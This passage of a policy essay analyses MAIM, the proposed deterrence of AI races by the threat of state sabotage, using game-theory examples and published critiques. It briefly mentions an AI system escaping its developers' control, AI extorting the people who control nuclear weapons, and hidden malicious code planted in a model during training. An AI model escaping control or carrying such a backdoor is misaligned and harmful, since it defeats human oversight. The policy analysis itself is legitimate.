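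Schram allows for an exception if a state could reliably ruin its rivals' programmes at almost no cost, since the rivals might then not bother to start. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that AI projects are easy to sabotage, AI would be closer to this case. Schram expects sabotage this effective to be difficult, since a determined state may accept huge costs or find countermeasures.

### Denial and punishment

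*Superintelligence Strategy* likens MAIM to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Both depend on states staying vulnerable, but they work differently.

Nuclear deterrence works mainly by punishment. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first attack (a second strike) can make the attacker regret it. Sabotage works by denial, because it stops the leading state from getting what it wanted from its AI programme.

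In the example, if the laggard could not respond, a shift of 0.3 would raise the leader's share of the future from 2.6 to 3.8. The laggard would have to threaten harm greater than this gain of 1.2 to deter the leader by punishment, or remove the gain to deter it by denial. Sabotage that halves the shift still leaves the leader 0.6 to gain, so a leader with a cheap programme might race anyway.

Denial has to come before the leader can use its new power, whereas punishment can come after the forbidden act. A laggard that discovers the programme too late therefore cannot rely on a threat to sabotage it. But denial gives the laggard a stronger motive to act. A state that retaliates after a nuclear attack recovers nothing, while removing half of a 0.3 shift is worth 0.6 to the laggard.

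MAIM relies on punishment as well as denial. The later steps of the escalation ladder include attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which would punish the leader without necessarily stopping its programme.

### A race without a second strike

The lack of a second strike is central to a model of the AI race by Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays I for the project and wins a prize V if the system is safe, which has probability π. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Assuming that the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

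First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Other state: −(1 − π)D

The expected cost of catastrophe is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them to decide whether to deploy before its rival. The state prefers to go first whenever V exceeds I/π. But its expected payoff from deploying is positive only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. In the range between these two values, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each state rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose by doing so.

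For instance, let I be 1, π be 0.5 and D be 10. A state wants to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 2, but deploying brings an expected loss unless the prize is worth more than 12. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, so that D is 20, the second threshold rises to 22 and the first stays at 2. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which a state wants to deploy first at an expected loss, without deterring any state from deploying.

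Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. If both sides can launch a second strike, a state that waits is safe, and only attacking risks destruction. With the same numbers, a state would attack only for a prize worth more than 12. But in the AI race, a state that waits loses everything if its rival succeeds and shares the catastrophe if its rival fails.

Tan does not discuss sabotage, but the model can include it. A state that waits can then stop its rival's deployment with some probability q. Sabotage reduces the risk of catastrophe equally for both states, so that risk still cancels out, but the first state to deploy is now less likely to win the prize. The value at which states start to rush becomes I/((1 − q)π). If sabotage works three times in four, this value rises from 2 to 8.

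Sabotage would therefore delay the rush without ending it. The prize at which deployment breaks even also rises, from 12 to 18, because the state may pay for a project that its rival then stops. The suicide region moves up but stays as wide as before. If a state that waits must spend 0.2 on sabotage, waiting becomes less attractive, and the rush begins at a prize of 6.4 instead of 8.

The size of the catastrophe affects whether the threat is worth carrying out. With these numbers, sabotage lowers the waiting state's expected loss by 3.75, and a worse catastrophe would increase this benefit. Even if the danger of catastrophe does not restrain the race, it might still give each state a strong reason to stop the other.

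Sabotage might also help with a problem that Tan says can arise late in the race. If a laggard learns through monitoring that its rival is about to deploy, it may rush out an unsafe system of its own. A laggard able to disable the rival's system could do that instead, though it might have very little warning.

All this assumes that the two states are equally capable and that one of them takes the whole prize. A state far behind its rival could not deploy first, so its choice would be closer to the one in the worked example.

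Tan proposes other remedies, including a treaty to share the prize. With the numbers above, the treaty would have to give the state that deploys second about 45% of the prize to make its rival wait as long as the two states' combined interests require. This is again a promise to share, and the winner would have to keep it after it no longer needed to.

### Vulnerability as a hostage

Sabotage might make such a promise enforceable. In the example, the leader gains 0.8 by breaking its promise to give the laggard 1.0 of the future. If the laggard could still wreck the leader's AI systems after power had shifted, it would in effect hold them hostage, and the leader would lose them by breaking its word.

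Sabotage has to threaten something valuable to the leader, and the laggard has to have a good enough chance of destroying it. Cheating would give the leader 3.8 of the future instead of 3.0. If successful sabotage would destroy all 3.8, the leader keeps its promise as long as it thinks sabotage has at least a 21% chance of working, or at least 42% if sabotage would destroy only half. Sabotage has to be this likely to work even after the leader has pulled ahead, when the leader may have much better AI to defend its systems.

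The laggard must also want to carry out the threat. If sabotage only destroyed what the leader had, the laggard would gain nothing but revenge. It would have a better reason to act if sabotage also restored some of its own bargaining power. Suppose it could reduce the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 at any time, without loss to itself. It could then expect 1.0 from a later war, exactly what the leader promised, so the leader would have to offer that much even without the promise.

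In that case, though, the shift that counts in bargaining is 0.1, not 0.3. The leader can have far better AI and benefit from it economically, but it cannot turn all of its lead into military power, because the laggard can take much of the lead away. A leader that wants AI mainly for wealth would find this more attractive than not racing at all.

In *Putting Yourself Out There*, Schram and Yoder make a related argument about limited conflict in general. When power is shifting, they argue, both the option of limited conflict and its use can help potential adversaries give credible assurances and build trust. The rising state in their model has private information, so it may be trying to convince a rival that is unsure about it. Assurance is harder in the hostage example, because the laggard already knows that the leader would cheat if it could do so safely.

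A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could safely break its promise, but no leader has that advantage while the laggard can still wreck its AI. A leader that intended to break its promise would therefore first use its lead to make its AI systems harder to attack. If the laggard expected to lose its means of sabotage before the promised share arrived, the best peace it could count on would again be worth 1.2, and it would attack while it still could.

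## Would AI shift power that far between nuclear-armed states?

The laggard does not need a threat that prevents the shift unless the shift would otherwise exceed the war threshold, which is 0.15 in the worked example. The example assumes a shift of 0.3 and a war whose winner takes everything. This is doubtful for two nuclear powers, because the loser could still destroy the winner's cities. Fearon argues in his 2025 chapter for the Perry World House volume that even superintelligence probably would not take away that ability.

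### Why nuclear vulnerability is hard to escape

A state could escape nuclear retaliation by destroying its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or by building a near-perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and the attacker could not rehearse them realistically. Fearon doubts that AI could estimate the odds reliably, since nobody has data on comparable attacks. Even with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, an attacker would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all.

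Decoys can make the attacker's task harder still. Fearon draws here on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that no computer could combine sensor data well enough to make such a strike possible. Commanders can also randomise by privately tossing a coin to choose between plans, and then no amount of intelligence will predict the choice before the order goes out. In the same way, a rock-paper-scissors player who picks at random does equally well on average against any opponent, however clever. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that adversaries in war generally learn quickly to avoid being predictable.

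A cyberattack might disable a rival's command systems without explosions. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate their nuclear systems from outside networks more thoroughly than they do now.

He considers a perfect defence even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that could not get missiles through might instead smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

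Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who control nuclear weapons. He objects to arguing from such powers, because if AI can do anything that physics allows, no policy offers protection. But extortion is an ordinary method of espionage, so it may be a more realistic threat than brainwashing.

### The nuclear floor under the laggard's share

Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Intense conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not forced it to give them up.

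If the chance of winning a war depends mainly on how much risk each side will accept, better AI changes that chance less than the example assumes. The laggard keeps some minimum share in later bargaining, however far the leader pulls ahead.

Suppose the laggard's nuclear weapons guarantee it a quarter of the future, or 1.0 out of 4. If the leader also gives it everything at stake in the present, peace is worth at least 2.0 to the laggard, compared with 1.8 from war. The laggard then has no reason to attack, however far power shifts. Any guarantee of at least 0.8, a fifth of the future, gives the same result.

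The leader's nuclear weapons also help keep the peace, because they make a preventive war more damaging to the laggard. If war lowers the laggard's payoff by 0.6 instead of 0.2, attacking is worth only 1.4, and a floor of 0.4 is enough to prevent it.

Whether the floor is really this high depends on what the states are bargaining over. Fearon's argument is most convincing when a state's own territory or the survival of its government is at stake. He accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory and might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If the dispute is mostly over things the laggard would not risk its cities for, such as influence over third countries, the floor could be well below a fifth.

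### What sabotage adds if the floor holds

Hendrycks and colleagues base their proposal partly on the danger that AI could rupture the balance of power. If nuclear weapons already limit what the state leading in AI can gain, there is less for sabotage to prevent.

Without a floor, sabotage that halves a 0.3 shift raises the laggard's share of the future from 0.2 to 0.8. With a floor of 1.0, the same sabotage gains it nothing, because it would have received 1.0 anyway. Even removing the whole shift would raise its share only to 1.4. If the laggard would lose 10 in a nuclear war, a 4% chance that sabotage leads to one would cancel that gain of 0.4. War was never the laggard's better option, so it would be taking this risk to improve its terms.

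Fearon thinks a sudden military advantage from AI, or a shift in the global balance of power, is too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks, though he does not discuss MAIM's sabotage threats at length. He worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups build biological weapons or spread disinformation.

Fearon's argument does not cover the other danger that MAIM is supposed to address, an AI system escaping its developers' control, and he says he has no considered view on that risk. A nuclear arsenal can deter a government but offers little protection against such a system. A laggard that fears such an escape might therefore still want to sabotage the leader's programme, even if it is confident that the leader could never conquer it.

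### The case for a larger shift

Rendall and colleagues collect reasons to expect a larger shift in power. In a 2023 survey, more than half the experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. AI might then find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or make missile defence work. It might also produce very rapid economic growth.

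Fearon argues that even a vastly larger economy would not let a state safely invade a nuclear power. The state would have to use its wealth to weaken its rival's ability to retaliate. Rapid technological progress is a stronger objection to Fearon than economic growth alone, because Fearon's argument relies on the laggard responding to each new threat with better hiding places, more decoys or other ways of delivering a bomb, all of which take time. If the leader's technology advanced faster than the laggard could adapt, the laggard's ability to retaliate might weaken for a few years, even if the laggard could eventually restore it.

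Fearon responds that the leader would face delays too, because factories have to build the weapons that AI designs and armed forces have to learn to use them. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge this objection, and also the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. How long the laggard might be exposed therefore depends on which side can turn ideas into working forces sooner, which nobody can observe in advance.

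Fearon does allow for smaller gains, as AI could make a first strike somewhat more likely to succeed or reduce the damage from retaliation. He expects the threatened state to take countermeasures, which could be dangerous too. For instance, missiles that need no communication after launch are harder to disrupt, but also harder to stop if launched by mistake. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. The floor could therefore remain in place while the risk of nuclear war rises.

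Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, racing to build it increases the risk of a war between great powers. Expecting that advantage gives one state a reason to race and its rival a reason to attack. If Fearon is right, both reasons are weaker.

### What the laggard believes

A laggard's leaders have to act before they know who is right. Karl Mueller, one of MAIM's critics at RAND, writes in the Perry World House volume that deterrence depends less on the true effects of advanced AI than on what decision-makers expect those effects to be. A government may attack if it thinks its rival will soon be able to carry out a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible.

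The worked example shows how much can depend on this belief. In the table below, the laggard decides based on the shift it expects, whatever the real shift is. War is worth 1.8 to it in every row.

| Shift the laggard expects | Best peace without a nuclear floor | Choice without a floor | Part of the shift that costless sabotage must remove to prevent war | Best peace with a floor of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
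| 0.10 | 2.0 | Accepts a deal | None | 2.0 |
| 0.15 | 1.8 | Indifferent | None | 2.0 |
| 0.20 | 1.6 | Attacks | 25% | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | Attacks | 40% | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | Attacks | 50% | 2.0 |

If the true shift is 0.1 but the laggard expects 0.3, the laggard starts an unnecessary war. The leader cannot correct this expectation with a promise, so the laggard would need evidence that the shift will be small.

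Most governments would probably be unsure whether their nuclear deterrent would survive AI, rather than simply wrong about it. Suppose the laggard thinks its nuclear weapons will probably guarantee it 1.0 of the future, but sees some chance that AI will make them useless, in which case it expects the full shift of 0.3 and a share of only 0.2. It prefers war if it puts that chance above 25%. A government persuaded by Fearon's argument that its deterrent will probably survive could therefore still prefer war.

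This uncertainty also gives sabotage a use it lacks when the floor is certain. Suppose sabotage halves any shift and lowers the laggard's payoff by 0.1, about the same as the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing 10 in a nuclear war. The laggard then prefers sabotage to waiting if it puts the chance that the floor fails above about 17%, and prefers war to sabotage only above 50%. The option of sabotage makes war less likely, but it also leads the laggard to attack the programme over fears too weak to make it go to war.

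All these figures are for a war that costs the laggard only 0.2. At a cost of 0.6, a laggard without the option of sabotage would go to war only if it put the chance of its deterrent failing above 60%. At a cost of 1.0, attacking is never worthwhile. War with a nuclear power could easily cost that much, which is a good reason to expect sabotage before open war.

Nobody knows what a real laggard would believe. Delaney expects China to follow American AI development closely, partly because American projects are poorly protected against spying, so its beliefs should have some basis in fact. But he notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that current methods will lead to superintelligence. Mueller adds that Beijing might be content to let the United States reach it first if China expected to copy the technology and put it to better use. An attack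 would then interrupt research that China hoped to exploit.

### When preventive attack is most likely

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine three scenarios for preventive war and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI, quotes the variables in the full RAND version of their study:

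- **The expected shift in power.** The danger is greatest if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a laggard may think it has time to catch up.
- **The effectiveness of an attack.** A laggard has less reason to attack if it would only delay the rival's programme.
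- **The cost of an attack.** This includes the risk of a general war. A laggard that expected a limited strike to turn into a nuclear exchange would have little reason to begin.
- **Whether conflict seems inevitable.** A laggard has more reason to attack if it expects a stronger rival to invade it or make excessive demands. In the example, the leader always takes as much as its new strength allows, which is a pessimistic assumption about its intentions.

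The danger would be severe only if leaders believed both that AI would leave them at the mercy of an enemy bent on their destruction and that force could prevent this without starting a general war that destroyed them anyway. Fearon's argument makes the first belief less reasonable. The enemy's nuclear weapons make the second hard to hold about a large attack, though a government might more easily hold it about covert sabotage.

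Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is for war, so sabotage could still be likely. The abstract of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still describes the probability of war as low, but extends its comparison of scenarios from preventive wars to preventive attacks.

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on artificial general intelligence than to prevent a rival from gaining one. A state with a monopoly expects its lead to shrink as others catch up, so it has a declining state's motive for war while it is still the stronger side. This creates a problem for MAIM, because a laggard's threat to sabotage the leader's AI might give the leader another reason to strike first.

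Under this framework, Clark points out, advisers who persuade officials to take advanced AI more seriously may help them prepare for it, but may also make them more willing to attack a rival that is close to building it. Mueller advises a leading state with an anxious rival not to exaggerate AI's military potential. He recognises that governments have limited influence over how AI is described, because companies attract investment by making large claims. Governments also do not always try to avoid exaggeration. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A more modest message might not reassure the rival much, since a leading state that intended to dominate would have the same reason to play down what its AI could do.

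## Would the threat be believed?

The leader's beliefs matter as much as the laggard's. A laggard may be sure that AI will ruin its position and have the means of sabotage ready, yet the leader may still race because it takes the threat for a bluff. For the threat to work, the leader has to believe four things about the laggard:

- It can do enough damage to make racing a bad choice.
- It would still want to attack when the moment came, knowing how the leader might respond.
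- It can say what would trigger an attack, clearly enough for the leader to avoid it.
- It will hold back if the leader complies.

The promise not to sabotage a target that complies is easy to overlook. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, but none concerns what happens to a target after it complies. Three concern the red line, and the rest concern the deterrer's capability and will, the size of the threat, and whether the target responds to costs and benefits.

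### Can the laggard do enough damage?

Rehman and colleagues doubt, in their RAND commentary on MAIM, that the threat would be believed. Michael Mazarr, a co-author of the commentary, repeats their objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The objection is strong against a plan to destroy a country's whole AI industry. A laggard that wanted to stop one project might have far fewer targets to hit, although the leader could rebuild data centres or move the training elsewhere.

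The commentary also argues that even a believable threat might not deter. Rehman and colleagues observe, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If the leading state loses its programme either way, it may as well try to finish it.

The worked example shows when this objection holds. A shift of 0.3 raises the leader's share of the future by 1.2. If the programme cost nothing and sabotage only removed that gain, the leader would race even if it thought sabotage was 90% likely to succeed, because it would lose nothing by trying. If the programme costs 0.3, the leader won't race once it thinks sabotage is more than 75% likely to succeed. If sabotage also does 0.5 of damage beyond removing the gain, a 53% chance of success is enough to deter the leader.

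The objection is therefore most serious for a programme that pays for itself along the way. Frontier AI is very expensive, which strengthens the threat, but companies can earn back some of the money by selling access to their models. The more they earn before any attack, the less the leader loses by risking one.

### Would it want to act?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the biggest problem with the threat is that the leading country could deter the sabotage. They point to the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

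In the example, a 6% chance of a nuclear war in which the laggard loses 10 would cancel what it gains by halving a 0.3 shift. If the sabotage has only an even chance of working, a 3% chance of war would cancel the expected gain. A government could easily think that missile strikes on American soil carry a higher risk than either figure, though it might think a covert cyberattack much safer. If the laggard's nuclear arsenal already protects its share of the future, even a small risk is harder to justify.

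But the leader's threat to retaliate has a similar weakness. Once sabotage has happened, escalating would not restore the programme and would expose the leader to the same nuclear danger. The leader might still retaliate to discourage further attacks, or because its public demanded it. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could commit in advance to massive retaliation, but call this risky.

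Retaliation against the laggard's own AI programme would probably deter it much less. Rehman and colleagues note that a state losing the race may gladly give up its weaker programme if the leader loses its stronger one. If each side destroys the other's programme and the power shift no longer happens, the laggard's expected future payoff rises from 0.2 to 1.4. It would therefore accept the loss of its own programme unless that programme was worth more than 1.2 to it.

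This makes the threat easier to believe, but a laggard that gains from the exchange may want it even if the leader has done nothing provocative. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* first models the race between the United States and China as a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both states choose sabotage. Later versions add AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition increases the incentive to compete.

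In the one-off game, nobody would doubt a state's willingness to sabotage its rival. But a state that will attack regardless of what its rival does gives that rival no reason to slow down. A comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently by one of the original paper's authors, suggests that stealing a rival's model is arguably a form of MAIM because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft might well reduce the power shift, but the laggard would want to steal a good model however the leader behaved, so the threat of theft also gives the leader no reason to slow down.

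Governments may also hesitate for reasons not included in the payoffs. Wildeford and Delaney note that people regard training AI as normal and legitimate, and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. Delaney adds in his later essay that cyberattacks are already normal between rivals, and that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on rival laboratories, or cyber commands to prepare attacks on data centres. They are probably right about preparation, but political leaders would have to order the attack and answer for the consequences.

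*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises that asked participants how the US government should respond to a sudden AGI crisis. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Their advice also depended on how much time they thought was left. People may recommend bolder action in an exercise, where they risk nothing, than they would take in office, but the link between expecting a first-mover advantage and favoring aggression matches what the theory predicts.

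### American and Chinese signals

Some American analysts now discuss such attacks openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advises the US government to hold an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The paper also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China develops it first.

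At an online event, Stokes, a former White House official, urged the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other parts of the government to start working out what they would need to know about China's progress to justify extreme measures. The measures under discussion included state-backed espionage and military strikes on Chinese data centres.

This advice comes from outside government, and it shows that at least one experienced analyst thinks sabotage and strikes are worth planning for. The recommendation to find out when the United States would act also suggests that Washington has not decided what would trigger action, so Beijing could not learn from Washington what to avoid. In the usual picture of MAIM, the state that is behind makes the threat, but here the United States, which most analysts think is ahead, would be preparing to stop a rival from catching up.

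China's leaders may not fear American AI enough to sabotage it. Mazarr writes that most reports on official Chinese perceptions agree that Chinese experts do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. These experts see the competition as gradual and think applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. CNAS similarly finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that China's AI community is not guided by it as Silicon Valley is.

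American leaders who accept these accounts would have little reason to expect Chinese sabotage soon. They might also dismiss a warning, because Delaney notes that China has a history of issuing "final warnings" that came to nothing. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones. If that is right, the Chinese view could change quickly as AI improves, and American leaders might be slow to notice.

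### What would trigger an attack?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works partly because nobody could mistake a nuclear attack for anything else, and that AI development has no equivalent. The United States could approach superintelligence through what they call "salami slicing", a series of small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify a Chinese attack.

Suppose the leader in the example builds up its 0.3 advantage in six steps of 0.05, and the laggard loses 0.2 of the future with each step. If the laggard would lose 0.3 by resorting to sabotage, including the risk of retaliation, then no single step is worth sabotaging, although the laggard loses 1.2 over all six.

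A laggard that looks ahead would weigh all the remaining steps together rather than each one separately. If an attack would stop the programme permanently but leave the leader's earlier gains intact, it is worth 1.2 before the first step, 0.4 after the fourth and only 0.2 after the fifth, when attacking is no longer worthwhile. The laggard therefore has the strongest motive to attack at the beginning, when it has the least evidence that the programme is dangerous. It could wait if an attack would also undo the earlier steps, but wrecking a data centre does not make researchers forget what they have learned or erase copies of a model stored elsewhere.

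Mazarr also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. He concludes that there would be no single moment when one state could impose its will on everyone else. If he is right, red lines will be hard to draw, but the laggard will also need them less. A leader that rises slowly has more time to offer the laggard acceptable terms. Small steps are more dangerous if they lead up to a sudden acceleration.

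Hendrycks and colleagues place their red line at that acceleration, the intelligence recursion. According to the comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a recursion would probably take months, and rivals could detect and disrupt it. Delaney thinks even this line is fuzzy. A company can hand over research to AI one task at a time, and could keep a few people formally in charge after they had stopped making real decisions.

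MIRI's checklist requires that a state be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line. A red line at full automation may fail this condition if the leader can get most of the benefit while people still do a small part of the work. The laggard could set the line earlier, such as at a certain amount of computing power, but the leader would then have to give up more research that threatens nobody.

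David Abecassis, another critic, argues that an intelligence recursion might also be too fast for rivals to respond to, lasting only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. They suggest that if it does prove too fast, the inspections they recommend could help states enforce earlier lines with a wider margin of safety.

### Can an unclear line deter?

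According to the TIME article that launched the proposal, MAIM can work only if the United States makes its position on destabilising rival projects clear. Hendrycks and Khoja now put more weight on ambiguity. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has announced exactly what a pilot must do before a NATO country shoots, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would shoot.

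An unclear line can restrain the leader more than a clear one. Suppose the leader gains 1.2 from a shift of 0.3 and proportionately less from smaller shifts. If it crosses the laggard's line, sabotage removes its whole gain and does 0.2 of further damage. If the leader knows that the line is at 0.2, it stops there. If it knows only that the line is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, it does best to stop at 0.125, accepting a one-in-eight chance that it has already crossed the line. If the further damage is 0.4 or more, it does best to stop at 0.1, where it runs no risk of sabotage.

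A clear line at 0.1 would restrain the leader just as well as an ambiguous one, without risking an accidental clash. Ambiguity is useful mainly if the leader would not believe a line that strict.

The calculation also assumes that the leader can tell how large a shift it is causing. The analogies with existing threats are weakest on this point. Everyone would notice if the power grid failed. MIRI describes American policy on Taiwan as "strategic ambiguity", but the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, which both sides would recognize. The uncertainty is mostly about how the United States would respond. With AI, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened that called for a response.

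Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague. They say a threat to respond to "AGI", for instance, would not effectively shape a rival's expectations. They expect governments to start with an ambiguous line and clarify it by discussing specific developments with each other.

If talking fails, they expect the early steps of the escalation ladder to show the leader that it has gone too far. Delaney agrees that gradual escalation could reveal China's limits and convince the United States that China is serious, while leaving time to negotiate before a war.

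How much the leader learns from each step depends on how much the laggard risks or gives up by taking it. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 40% chance that the laggard is serious, meaning willing to go to the top of the ladder. A serious laggard always takes the next step, and a bluffing one takes it a third of the time. The leader should then raise its estimate to 67% after one step and 86% after two. But if a bluffing laggard were also certain to take the first step, the leader would learn nothing from it. Cheap, low-risk cyberattacks are a sensible first step because they are unlikely to cause a war, but for the same reason they are weak evidence that the laggard would risk one.

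An escalation ladder also takes time to climb, so it works better against a programme that approaches the line over several months than against one that crosses it in a week.

Rehman and colleagues fear that uncertainty about the critical moment would make both sides dangerously suspicious, and they warn of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". An ambiguous line would add to this danger if even the laggard did not know when it would attack. The ambiguity in the example is much safer because only the leader is unsure.

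### The problem with cyber threats

Cyberattacks are among the forms of sabotage a laggard might be most willing to use, but they are also among the hardest to threaten. Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay explain why in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), which concerns attacks on nuclear command systems. A state can display its missiles without making them less useful, but a cyberattack usually depends on a flaw that the target doesn't know about. If the attacker proves it can get in, the target can find the flaw and fix it.

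A laggard that keeps quiet about its sabotage weapon preserves it, but the leader may then race because it believes its systems are secure. If it does, the laggard attacks, and the two states fight a conflict that better information could have prevented. Japan was in much the same position as the laggard before its 1904 war with Russia.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Brendan Green and Austin Long, 2020) argues that a state has more reason to reveal a secret military capability if it has others that could do the same job and does not expect its rival to find an effective countermeasure. Suppose the laggard has three independent ways into the leader's systems, each with a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 88%. If the laggard reveals one and the leader closes it, that chance falls to 75%. If the laggard had only one way in, the chance would fall from 50% to zero.

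However, the leader may not need to see a particular weapon. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right that security at most AI laboratories is remarkably lax, the leader's own officials can work out that a capable government could probably get in. This general knowledge makes the threat believable without revealing a specific flaw, but it is less helpful for judging whether an attack would stop a project or only interrupt it.

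Delaney describes an unusual threat that might need no proof. China could insert hidden malicious code into an American model during training, or claim to have done so. If the United States could not rule this out, it might be afraid to use the model for sensitive military work. But a laggard could make the same claim without having inserted any code. The leader would probably check its models more carefully and might ignore the claim if it found nothing.

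Covert sabotage also raises the question of who did it. Wildeford and Delaney list uncertain attribution among MAIM's weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of losing a project can discourage a state from starting one, even if the state would never learn who was responsible.

This reply works for sabotage as denial, but it fits badly with their suggestion that early attacks can act as a message, since the leader has to realise that an attack took place and why. A spoiled training run might look like an engineering failure. Suppose the leader thinks beforehand that there is a 20% chance of sabotage, and that a run fails 75% of the time if sabotaged and 25% of the time otherwise. After a failure, it should put the chance of sabotage at only 43%. It would probably fix what it took to be a fault and try again.

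The laggard could privately admit what it had done, but it would then give up some of its protection against retaliation. Covert attacks are hard to punish because the victim is unsure whom to blame, and the same uncertainty makes them poor warnings. Missile strikes would leave much less doubt about who was responsible, and the laggard can show in advance that it has the missiles. But it would probably be far more reluctant to use them.

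### Would the laggard hold back?

A leader that believes every part of the threat may still refuse to comply if it doubts that complying will keep it safe. Reid Pauly calls this problem the "assurance dilemma" in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024), a study of coercion between states. A coercer has to convince its target that it will punish it for defying but not for complying. Steps that make the threat more convincing can make its promise not to punish compliance less convincing. For example, a laggard that has installed malicious code throughout the leader's data centres has a powerful threat, but the code remains there after the leader complies.

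In the earlier calculation, a programme cost the leader 0.3, and sabotage did 0.5 of damage on top of removing the gain. The leader stayed out if it thought racing carried more than a 53% chance of a successful attack. Suppose it now also expects a 30% chance of an attack on its remaining AI industry if it stays out, with the same damage of 0.5. The threat then deters it only if it thinks racing carries more than a 62% chance of a successful attack. If it thought a successful attack was equally likely either way, the 0.5 of damage would not affect its choice, and it would stay out only if that chance were above 75%.

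The laggard has reasons to keep its promise. Sabotage risks retaliation, and the laggard gains less from an attack once the leader has stopped. Fear of escalation therefore makes the promise more credible, even though it makes the threat less so. But a laggard with an ambitious programme of its own might still attack after the leader stops, in order to overtake it. Rehman and colleagues' point about trading programmes also makes the promise harder to believe, because the trade is attractive to a laggard that simply wants to close the gap.

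Delaney suggests a way to make the promise more convincing. If China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead itself, the United States would probably escalate. But he expects that a China worried enough about superintelligence to attack would also be willing to limit its own programme in return for an American slowdown. Such limits would give the United States some evidence that China wanted to stop the race and not just win it.

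Mazarr goes further and proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. He concedes that they trust each other too little for such promises to solve the problem alone. A full commitment would also give up the threat that MAIM depends on. The laggard could instead promise not to attack as long as the leader stayed below a certain line, but it would have to say where the line was. Leaving the line vague might make the leader cautious, but the leader would not know how much restraint was enough to avoid an attack.

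The laggard might also demand more once the leader has slowed down, and each concession could leave the leader less able to refuse the next demand. A leader that expects this may prefer to resist at the start, while it is still well ahead.

Finally, a laggard can keep a conditional promise only if it can tell whether the leader has met the condition. If the leader stops but cannot prove it, a frightened laggard may attack anyway. The leader knows this, so it has less reason to stop.

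## What happens if the leader can hide its progress?

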